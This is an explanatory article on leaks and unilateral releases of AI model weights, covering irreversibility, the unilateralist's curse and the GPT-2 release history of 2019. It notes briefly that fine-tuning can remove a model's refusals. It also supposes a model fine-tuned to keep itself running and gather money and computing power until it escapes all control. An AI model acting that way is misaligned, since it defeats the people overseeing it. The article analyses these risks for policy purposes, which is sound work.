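# Leaks and unilateral releases of AI model weights

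## What model weights are and why published copies cannot be recalled

An AI model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them has the model. Many AI companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model, which is then called a hosted model. Other companies put the weights online for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Weights can also leak, which happens when someone with access to them publishes them without permission. In a unilateral release, a company decides on its own to publish its weights, regardless of the views of others who could do the same or would be affected. Leaks and unilateral releases differ greatly, both legally and morally, but both put copies of the weights on machines that the developer does not control.

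### From training run to file

A language model is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in text as a list of numbers. At each step it multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next step. The last step produces a score for every word or word fragment that might follow. One unit in the chain computes something like f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ), where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and f is a fixed function. The further a weight is from zero, the more its input affects the result. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this role when it defines weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input.

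Before training, the weights are random. The developer runs text through the model, compares its predictions with the words that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. Training uses thousands of specialised chips, and the developer also pays for failed attempts and salaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

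The expensive part of making an AI model is finding the weights, and anyone who copies them avoids repeating that work. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier with 2.8 trillion weights. The download was 1.56 terabytes, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It fits on an ordinary two-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second.

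Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private, which is why careful writers call such models "open-weight" rather than "open source". Without the data and code, nobody can rebuild the model from scratch, but anyone who has the weights can run it without rebuilding it.

### What a holder can do

The simplest use of weights is to run them, on one's own machines or rented ones, without the developer monitoring them. Running them in-house appeals to hospitals and law firms because confidential records never leave the building.

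A holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as the original training but takes a tiny fraction of the computation, because it starts from finished weights. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and a small number of harmful examples can be enough, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Removing filters takes even less effort. Developers often place separate filters around a model to screen what goes in and what comes out, but someone who runs the model at home can leave them off, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and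 colleagues, 2026).

The third option is to compress the model, either by storing each weight less precisely ("quantisation") or by removing weights that matter little ("pruning"). This makes the model smaller and cheaper but somewhat worse. Moonshot's own file averages about four and a half bits per weight, and *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a third party's version on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses fewer. If every weight were stored at two and a half bits, the whole model would take up a little under 0.9 terabytes.

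Finally, a holder can pass the model on, altered or not. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) stresses that none of these steps requires the developer's cooperation or even its knowledge. They do require hardware and skill, and a great deal of both for the largest models. As a result, far more people hold a copy than are able to modify it.

### How weights and access reach other people

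| Route | Who decides | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer | Watch and limit use, patch the model, cut off a customer, close the service |
| Gated release of files | The developer, person by person | Turn down new applicants, pursue a recipient who breaks the terms |
| Open release | The developer | Stop offering the file, ask other sites to drop it, publish a newer version |
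| Leak | One person with access and no permission | Ask sites to remove copies, take legal action |
| Theft | The thief | Close the security hole, call the police, ask sites to remove any copies that appear |

A developer keeps far more control over a hosted model than over one whose weights it has published, and OpenAI has released both kinds. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Four months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which, by Casper and colleagues' count, was being downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have corrected only its own copy.

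Tse and colleagues note that customers have also overridden safeguards on hosted models when the host let them fine-tune through its interface. The host can still withdraw that service once it notices.

A Microsoft employee writing as vaidyas (2026) defines gated models in *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* as models behind an access boundary that the owner sets. The term can cover access to a server running the model or to the weight files themselves. If approved users can only reach a server, the owner can tighten access later. If they can download the files, the owner controls only who gets the first copies, and preventing further spread depends on every recipient keeping the files private. Meta released LLaMA to researchers this way in 2023, and the weights leaked within days.

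Developers can release a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the risk framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered broader hosted access, and released the full weights last. It could have stopped or turned back at any point before releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them afterwards.

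An open release usually comes with a licence, but this gives the developer only weak control over how the weights are used, because the uses that worry developers most tend to come from people who don't fear a lawsuit. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly forbade military use.

In a leak, a single person decides to release the weights. That person could be a junior employee, an approved researcher or a customer who has the files. A thief, by contrast, may have good reason to keep quiet, so the developer may not learn that a copy exists. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They also judged that data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some of the necessary protections, such as securing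 the supply of hardware, would take years.

### Why deleting the original does not help

If a developer regrets a release the same afternoon and deletes the original file, any copies already downloaded will still work. Each copy is complete and doesn't need a connection to the place it came from.

Nobody tracks the copies of model weights kept in private storage. Hugging Face can count downloads, but the count does not show who still has the file or how many times they have copied it since. A copy can sit unnoticed for months and then reappear. In 2026 Microsoft removed an image model called Mage-Flow from Hugging Face, and a user, M-vdBerg, who had saved it beforehand, put it back up. In *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg describes the upload as byte-identical to the original, provides checksums for verifying downloads, cites the permissive licence under which Microsoft had published the model, and offers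 to take the copy down if a rights holder asks. Even with a re-hoster this cooperative, deleting the upload would not remove the copies that other people had downloaded in the meantime.

People can re-host model weights within hours of their release. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. By then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. In September 2025 Microsoft took down the code and the larger version of a speech-generating model ten days after release. It had found people using the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). On the same day a user announced a backup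 of both code and weights, in a software package also titled *VibeVoice* (2025). The package's page preserves the first wording of Microsoft's notice, in which the company promised to keep the project offline "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could not prevent such use by changing its own pages, because the weights were already available elsewhere.

Weights can also be shared peer-to-peer, with no central server whose owner could receive a complaint. In a system such as BitTorrent, everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) names peer-to-peer sharing as a way for users to redistribute weights over the developer's objections.

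A recall would require every holder to delete their copy. Even if only a thousand people held copies, and each independently had a 99% chance of deleting theirs on request, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly one in 23,000. The developer would also have no way to check whether they had.

### What a takedown achieves

Takedowns still help. Bengio and colleagues write that when Hugging Face or GitHub removes a model, this creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, who search, find nothing and give up. Motivated people look for the model elsewhere.

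Copies on other sites are easiest to see with image models, where sites ban whole categories of model. In May 2025 the sharing site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, and users organised to archive more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face (*Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025). For *Monet* (2026), Wang, Xu and Lin collected 23,947 image models that their makers openly advertised for purposes the major sites prohibit or restrict, and found that 40.76% had mirrors on more than one site. They also found that 11.99% remained reachable after a ban on the original site, but their abstract gives this as a share of all the models and their introduction as a share of those listed on CivArchive, an archive with no published content policy.

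The study covers only models that are still publicly accessible, so it omits any that a takedown erased from the public web, and its figures do not measure how often takedowns succeed. The figures also mostly concern small image models and add-ons, which are far easier to store and re-host than a 1.56-terabyte file. They do show that models routinely stay available after a ban when people want them badly enough.

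A developer also cannot force people who hold published weights to update them. A company that hosts its model can fix a flaw once for all users, but when the publisher of an open-weight model releases a fixed version, anyone who prefers the old behaviour can keep using the old file. Researchers have proposed encrypting weights so that they run only after an authorised unlocking step, but Tse and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of a frontier model.

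Hardly anyone disputes that releasing weights is irreversible. Bengio and colleagues write that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Kapoor and colleagues, who set out the benefits of open models at length, agree, and so does Z.AI, which publishes open weights itself. Permanence is also part of what users like about open weights. Companies regularly retire their hosted models, and scientists who relied on one can then no longer repeat their experiments, whereas they can keep using a downloaded copy. The disagreement is about the marginal effect, meaning the difference a release makes compared with what people could have done without it.

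### Two kinds of unaligned ends

A release might lead to harm in two ways. A user might use the model to pursue "unaligned ends", meaning goals that conflict with human interests, or the model might pursue such ends itself. People arguing about open weights often don't distinguish between the two.

In the first sense, a person has the harmful goal and the model does what that person wants. For example, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common way to produce synthetic child sexual abuse material.

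In the second sense, someone builds the goal into the model, which then pursues it without further instruction. No documented case illustrates this as well, so the example here is hypothetical. Someone fine-tunes a capable model to keep itself running and gather money and computing power, connects it to the internet, and leaves it unattended. An arrest would stop the image-maker in the previous example, but it would not stop this system. If nobody else could stop it either, the result would be what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

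The evidence for the two risks is very uneven. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than hosting the model does. That is a fair description of the record so far, but it may not hold for future models. They say they will add the risk if evidence appears.

The decision to publish weights is made once, often by a handful of people. Afterwards, everyone with a copy decides whether to fine-tune it, for what purpose, and whether to publish the result. Tse and colleagues sort these people into four groups: ordinary users who take models as they find them, skilled developers with a single machine, professional engineering teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. A release reaches all four groups at once, and they supply one another. One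 competent team, for example, can remove the safeguards and upload a version that ordinary users run as it is. How much does a single release increase the number of actors able to turn a frontier-level system toward unaligned ends?

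## The unilateralist's curse applied to releasing weights

Often several groups are each able to release a model's weights. Suppose five groups hold the same weights, and four think that publishing them would do more harm than good. If the fifth disagrees and publishes, the other four can do nothing about it, so whether the weights are released depends entirely on the most optimistic group.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the step happens more often than is good. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who introduced a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants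 destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The model

The model has N actors, each able to take the same step. The step has a true value V* for the world, which is positive if it does good overall and negative if it does harm. Nobody knows V*. Each actor sees V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the total is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is below x.

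When V* is negative, an actor wrongly goes ahead if the error is larger than −V*, which happens with probability 1 − F(−V*). The actor holds back with probability F(−V*), and all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore:

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

For model weights, N is the number of groups that could each publish the same weights, and V* is what publishing them is worth to the world. If V* = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so each group has about a 16% chance of publishing. The chance that at least one group publishes is 50% with four groups, 58% with five and 97% with twenty, even though each group's own chance stays the same.

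More harmful releases are less likely. At V* = −2, a single group publishes about 2% of the time, and at least one of twenty does so 37% of the time. At V* = −3, the chance that at least one of twenty publishes is 3%. With these numbers of groups, the curse mainly affects releases whose harm is real but hard to see. As N grows, though, the chance of at least one release approaches 100% for any level of harm, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove this in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper.

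The idea comes from auctions. If every bidder makes an honest but imperfect estimate of what an item is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins and tends to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. Unlike an overoptimistic bidder, who loses their own money, an overoptimistic publisher imposes the loss on everyone.

### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which an actor in this position should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest several ways to do this.

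The actors could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This works well when it is possible, but the actors may not know who the others are, and the evidence may be dangerous to share. A company that has learned how its model helps with weapons might not want to send the details to every rival. Even people who have seen the same evidence often disagree.

They could also each set a higher threshold for acting. The best threshold depends on how often steps of this kind turn out well. Bostrom and colleagues assume that V* follows a standard normal distribution, so that good and bad steps are equally common, and that each actor's estimate has a standard normal error. A lone actor should then act on any estimate above zero, but two actors should each wait for an estimate above about 0.54, and four for one above about 1. For four groups and a release worth −1, raising the threshold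 from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of publication from 50% to about 9%. A release worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

Finally, the actors could keep their own opinions but defer to, for example, a regulator, a professional body or a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974 American microbiologists paused work on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Where a vote is impractical, an actor can imagine one and act only if the others would probably approve.

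The model's assumptions give the following results for five actors:

| Rule | Chance of publishing if V* = −1 | Chance of publishing if V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor follows its own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| Each actor uses the best threshold, about 1.1 | 8% | 95% |
| One arbitrarily chosen actor decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The actors average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
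| Any actor can veto | Under 0.1% | 42% |

If every actor had a veto over publication, the curse would work in reverse. The most pessimistic actor would decide, and more than half of the releases worth +1 would never happen.

Deferring to the law has a particular weakness for weights, because a country's laws stop at its borders. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone obeys national law, countries take the place of individual actors, and the most permissive country decides whether a release happens. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of release policies, Commey (2026) notes that American chip export controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

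### What rational actors would do

The actors in the basic model don't consider what the others' inaction might imply. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a theory of jury voting to show that rational actors would consider this, and that doing so changes the result a great deal. The theory comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which studied juries that need a unanimous verdict.

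In the post's version, a release is equally likely to be good or bad, and each actor gets a private signal that is right 75% of the time. Publishing a bad release is as bad as withholding a good one. If the release is bad and everyone follows their signal, the chance that at least one of N actors publishes it is 1 − 0.75^N, which approaches 100% as N grows.

A rational actor notices that its choice matters only if nobody else publishes. Suppose one of five actors gets a good signal, and the other four publish only if theirs are good. If those four stay silent, they must all have seen bad signals. The good signal cancels one bad one and leaves three, each of which multiplies the odds against the release by three. The odds are then 27 to 1 that publishing would be a mistake, so the actor should hold back.

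But if every actor reasons this way, they all stay silent whatever their signal, and the silence carries no information. An actor with a good signal should then publish. If all the actors behave alike, the solution is for each one with a good signal to publish only with some probability g. A set of strategies is an equilibrium when no actor could do better by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs.

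To find g, note that a good signal makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of publishing. For the actor to be willing to leave the decision to chance, the others' silence has to bring those odds back to even. Each of the others stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75g if the release is good and 1 − 0.25g if it is bad, so g must satisfy:

((1 − 0.25g) / (1 − 0.75g))^(N−1) = 3

For fifteen actors, g is about 15%. As N grows, g shrinks and N × g approaches 2 ln 3, or about 2.2. If the release is bad, a quarter of the actors get a misleading good signal, so the expected number who publish is about 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.55. The chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−0.55), or about 42%. If the release is good, there is a 19% chance that nobody publishes it.

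The chance of a harmful release stays well below 100%, but it is still higher than the 25% error rate of one actor deciding alone. The limit depends heavily on the stakes. If publishing a bad release is 7/3 times as bad as withholding a good one, the chance of publishing a bad one tends to about 12%, but the actors then withhold about 69% of the good ones.

Majority voting does far better with the same signals. Fifteen actors voting approve a bad release less than 2% of the time and reject a good one equally rarely. A vote uses all fifteen signals, and the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, as long as each signal is independent and right more than half the time. Actors who can't communicate have to guess what the others saw based only on the fact that nobody has published.

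In laboratory tests, most people don't reason like the rational actors. In one experiment that Niederle and Vespa (2023) review in *Cognitive Limitations*, each participant joined two computers in a majority vote on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of seven red and three blue. One computer always voted red, and the other was programmed to vote for the ball's actual colour. The participant's vote could matter only if the computers disagreed, which happened only when the ball was blue, so the right vote was always blue. Only about 15% of participants chose it. When the experimenters told people that their vote would count only if the computers disagreed, 54% did. In a related experiment, about three-quarters of participants voted correctly after seeing the computers disagree, but only 20% did when they went back to voting without seeing the computers' votes.

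*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites contrary evidence, including a study of federal auctions in which firms bid rationally to an impressive degree and a jury experiment in which individuals' votes broadly fitted the theory. Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, object that such jury experiments can't show whether people who vote against their signal do so because they drew the right inference or for some other reason. The auction evidence is more relevant to AI companies, but a firm that bids repeatedly can see when it has overpaid. A company deciding whether to publish weights gets few such chances to learn, and it may never find out how much harm a release did.

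### The case for acting alone

Many people now admire the mavericks and whistle-blowers of the past. Bostrom and colleagues concede it is "not at all clear" that following their principle in the past would have done more good than harm. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. In the 2013 version of the paper, they also discuss Galileo, who on this principle should perhaps have obeyed the Church, and call the implication "embarrassing".

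Hornbein (2020) builds on this concession in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Hornbein argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, and that a general rule of conformity would further hinder progress. Hornbein accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but thinks that people in those fields already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals acting alone play at most a minor part. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a particular step should point to its specific harms.

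Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also argue that the curse could have been useful in the past because it offset too much deference to authority, and that it could still do harm wherever that deference has faded. If the second argument is right, whether the curse does harm in a given field depends on how much people there defer to authority. In AI, companies win attention and customers by releasing models, and open release has many enthusiastic supporters, so there seems to be little excess deference for the curse to offset.

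Hornbein's exception for weapons doesn't settle the matter for weights either. Experts disagree about how dangerous a given model is, and many people who publish models mean well. In 2019, one student decided not to release a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, but other well-meaning people released their own.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions often keep the problem under control. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, even if a more cautious colleague wouldn't, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most when the risk is a rare disaster, the field is poorly regulated or the technology is new, and wrote that all three would apply to future AI.

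A drug like the one in Armstrong's example passes through further checks before it reaches patients, and a regulator can withdraw it afterwards. Published weights have neither safeguard. Nobody can recall them, so any check has to come before publication, when the most optimistic actor can skip it.

### How well the model fits weights

The model assumes that the actors' errors are independent, but groups deciding about the same weights may read the same safety tests, hire from the same universities and have the same blind spots. Correlated errors make a harmful release less likely than the formula implies. If the errors of twenty groups have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one publishes at V* = −1 falls from 97% to about 65%. Correlation also makes voting, the best remedy, less effective, because voters who share a blind spot can't correct one another. With the same correlation,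 even an unlimited number of voters would wrongly approve the release about 8% of the time.

The actors in the model also care only about the common good, whereas companies have their own interests. Commey describes how these can favor either publishing weights or keeping them private. A company might publish weights to undercut a rival's product or to make its own model the industry standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. A company that sells hosted access has a reason to keep weights private even when publishing would be better for the world.

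These opposing interests do not cancel out. Suppose that an interest in openness adds 1 to a company's estimate, and an interest in hosting subtracts 1. At V* = −1, with three hosting companies and one that gains from openness, the chance that at least one releases the weights is 53%, slightly higher than with four companies that have no commercial interest. The caution of the three hosting companies doesn't prevent a release, because the fourth can publish alone. Better evidence would also do little to restrain a company that knows a release is harmful but profits from it.

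People may also disagree about what matters. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that releasing the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could produce "digital feudalism". R Street Institute's *Model Panic* presents fear of open models as benefiting China. These writers disagree partly about facts, which better evidence could settle. But even with identical forecasts, someone who fears concentrated power above all might publish a model that someone who fears engineered pandemics would keep private. In that case, there is no single V* that one of them has misjudged, and sharing evidence won't resolve their disagreement.

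A vote can still settle a disagreement between people with different values, but somebody has to choose who votes. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among those able to act leaves out people the action would affect, as well as people who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was wrong. For example, a researcher who considers frontier models too dangerous to build has no weights to publish, and so would have no vote if only people with weights could take part.

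V* is also harder to determine for weights than for rabbits. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that the risks of open models should be judged by their marginal effect, so V* depends on what else is available. Once a rival has published an equally capable model, another release adds less harm and less good. *Model Panic* reports that GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, came within one percentage point of leading American models. A company with a similar model could reasonably think its own release mattered less.

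Problems arise when a company justifies publishing by relying on a rival's release that hasn't happened yet. If five companies each decide that publishing is harmless because one of the others is about to publish, all five may publish when none would have otherwise. Even if the prediction is correct, publishing early may cause harm in the time before the rival's release. Commey points out that a state agency might soon steal or copy a comparable model, while amateurs would usually have no substitute until someone published one.

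### Leaks for any reason

The curse concerns people who are trying to do the right thing. Holders of weights may also leak them for money, out of anger, to impress their friends, or by putting them on a badly configured server. A simpler model covers all of these cases. Let q be the probability that any one holder leaks the weights during the period that matters. If N holders act independently, the chance of at least one leak is:

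P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at 0.1%, the chance of a leak is about 10% for 100 holders, 63% for 1,000, and over 99% for 5,000. The 0.1% figure is illustrative, but a group can be likely to leak even when almost everyone in it is reliable.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar formula to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay secret. It estimated leak rates from three secrets that did come out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance; the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The rates ranged from about 0.0004% to 0.025% per person per year. With 1,000 holders over five years, the simple model gives a 2% to 71% chance of a leak at these rates. A q of 0.1% over five years would be near the top of the range of rates, while the same q over one year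 would be four times the highest rate.

These figures are a weak guide to leaks of model weights. Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as sharing its secret, although far fewer probably knew, which makes the estimated rate too low. Grimes also used only secrets that came out, which pushes the estimate up. All three leaks exposed wrongdoing, whereas someone who leaks weights may have different reasons.

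The value of q can change with holders' incentives. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* draws on the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that people are more likely to give away a secret when they have little to lose and a lot to gain. So q should fall if each copy of the weights carries a hidden mark identifying its holder, which makes leaking riskier, and rise if an anonymous upload would make the leaker a hero online.

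Holders also differ in q, and the least reliable can account for most of the total risk. One careless customer with a 10% chance of leaking adds as much risk as about 105 employees with a 0.1% chance each. Better deliberation or a majority vote among the holders won't stop someone who would ignore the result. The developer has to give the weights to fewer people, choose them more carefully, or make the files harder to copy.

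## GPT-2, 2019: one student held back and others released

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a few lines of text into several coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the largest version. Over the next nine months other groups built models of similar size. Some kept theirs private and others put them online. The fullest account is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including OpenAI staff and people who copied the model.

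### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word. It made the model in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared misuses including misleading news stories, impersonation, fake social media posts and spam. It published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, and withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

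A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane how the worry had grown inside the lab. The employee remembered generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit in an airport, and colleagues saying the model should not be released before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Staff also wanted to set a precedent, because they expected far more capable models within a few years and thought researchers should get used to withholding things before it really mattered. They were also in a hurry because Google researchers had just named "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use for a related design.

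In May OpenAI published a version with 355 million weights and began calling its approach "staged release". It wanted to see what people did with a small model before publishing a bigger one. A version with 774 million weights followed in August. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four academic groups access to the larger models so that they could study misuse, bias and ways of detecting machine-written text (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

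### The argument over withholding

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a day after the announcement that academics in the field were largely negative about the decision. They thought the model was nothing special and OpenAI was after publicity. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether to withhold the model, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

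Shevlane thinks the suspicion was almost inevitable. A powerful new capability earns scientific credit, so a lab that warns about its own model also seems to be boasting. Progress in AI also comes in small steps, which makes it hard to say why one model is dangerous when the last one wasn't. One researcher added "So it's dangerous now" after noting that GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

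The magazine The Gradient published a case for each side. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (Zhang, 2019) distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. Knowing about bombs doesn't protect people from them, so society has to restrict access. Photoshop lost most of its power to deceive once everyone had heard of it, and Zhang expected the same of generated text. Zhang therefore argued that the best protection was to make the technology as widely known as possible, but would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

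Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that people can learn to distrust photographs more easily than writing, which they use for most of their communication. GPT-2 could cheaply produce unlimited short, varied comments in support of any cause, and so fake public opinion. Zelikman expected someone to publish a copy within months, and conceded that governments and large companies could build their own, but still favoured withholding the model because it gave lawmakers some time and let researchers practise on a low-stakes case.

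Connor Leahy's decision depended on what withholding GPT-2 was meant to achieve. One published copy would defeat an effort to keep the model away from spammers, but each person who held back would still help get researchers used to caution.

### Connor Leahy's copy

Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had never worked with this type of model, or with Google's specialised chips, before he set out to rebuild GPT-2. It took him about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. He started from the code OpenAI had published with its small model, which he told Shevlane was "basically 80% of what you need".

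The computing power, which he valued at about $43,000, came free from a Google programme that lends chips to researchers. He had nearly given up at one point because the chips he had borrowed did not have enough memory. Google's team then asked him for feedback on the hardware and whether he was writing about it. He mentioned that he was trying to build GPT-2 and would need a much bigger system, and they offered him one. He told Shevlane that the email arrived during a lecture and that he almost fell off his chair.

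Leahy distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also attracted him. "It was much cooler to do something scary," he told Shevlane. In June 2019 he announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

Leahy emailed OpenAI at the same time, and by the next day he was talking with Jack Clark, who led its policy team, and some of GPT-2's developers on a call. Clark went into more detail about misuse than the announcement had, and brought up Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy found this informative and became less sure of his view, but he still leaned towards publishing.

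Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris conceded that publishing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but he was worried about much more powerful systems later on. He argued that if labs felt pressure to release every model immediately, they might one day rush out a dangerous one, and that OpenAI's delay was an early attempt to establish a more cautious norm. Leahy changed his mind straight away, because he did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break that norm.

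Clark's argument relied on a forecast of harm, which Leahy could dispute. Shlegeris's argument held even if GPT-2 was harmless, so Leahy could accept it without changing his opinion of the model. This was close to Bostrom and colleagues' "comply in action, defy in thought". Leahy's view of the people involved may also have influenced him. He already admired Shlegeris's institute, and the friendly call with OpenAI had made the lab seem less like a behemoth to him.

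Leahy's model also turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. Researchers measure language models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On a test of long passages, his model scored 109 and GPT-2 scored 8.6, according to Leahy's *Addendum*. He had let training and test data mix, and he found out how weak the model was only with OpenAI's help. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public.

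He therefore gave up less by holding his model back than he would have with a true copy. But he believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them, and he was "very tempted" to carry on. He also thought someone could use his weights as a shortcut to a better model. He stopped work on his model anyway, which suggests that he found the argument at least partly persuasive.

### The Brown and Salesforce releases

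By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, which was then building a chatbot, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news but deferred out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code without the weights. Shevlane argues that companies find such restraint easier than universities do, because they can stop employees from publishing and have staff whose job is to think about bad press.

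On 20 August OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible", and noted that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published one. Their model scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. *OpenGPT-2* pointed out that neither student had experience of language modelling, and argued that many others could therefore do the same, so withholding the model would protect nobody.

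Leahy had given people several weeks to talk him out of releasing his model, but the Brown students gave no advance notice. They had written to GPT-2's developers with technical questions and got no answer, and they never discussed the release with OpenAI's policy team. Google's team, which had supplied computing power to both Leahy and the students, had asked the students to publish quietly because Leahy's project had drawn too much attention. Nobody from OpenAI or Shlegeris's institute had a chance to present the students with the argument that had persuaded Leahy.

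In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had announced Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. They did not post the largest version publicly, though they sent it to researchers who asked by email, and they published the training code. Gokaslan and Cohen adapted that code, so they had to supply only data and computing power.

One training run cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students used $500,000 of free computing to train ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000.

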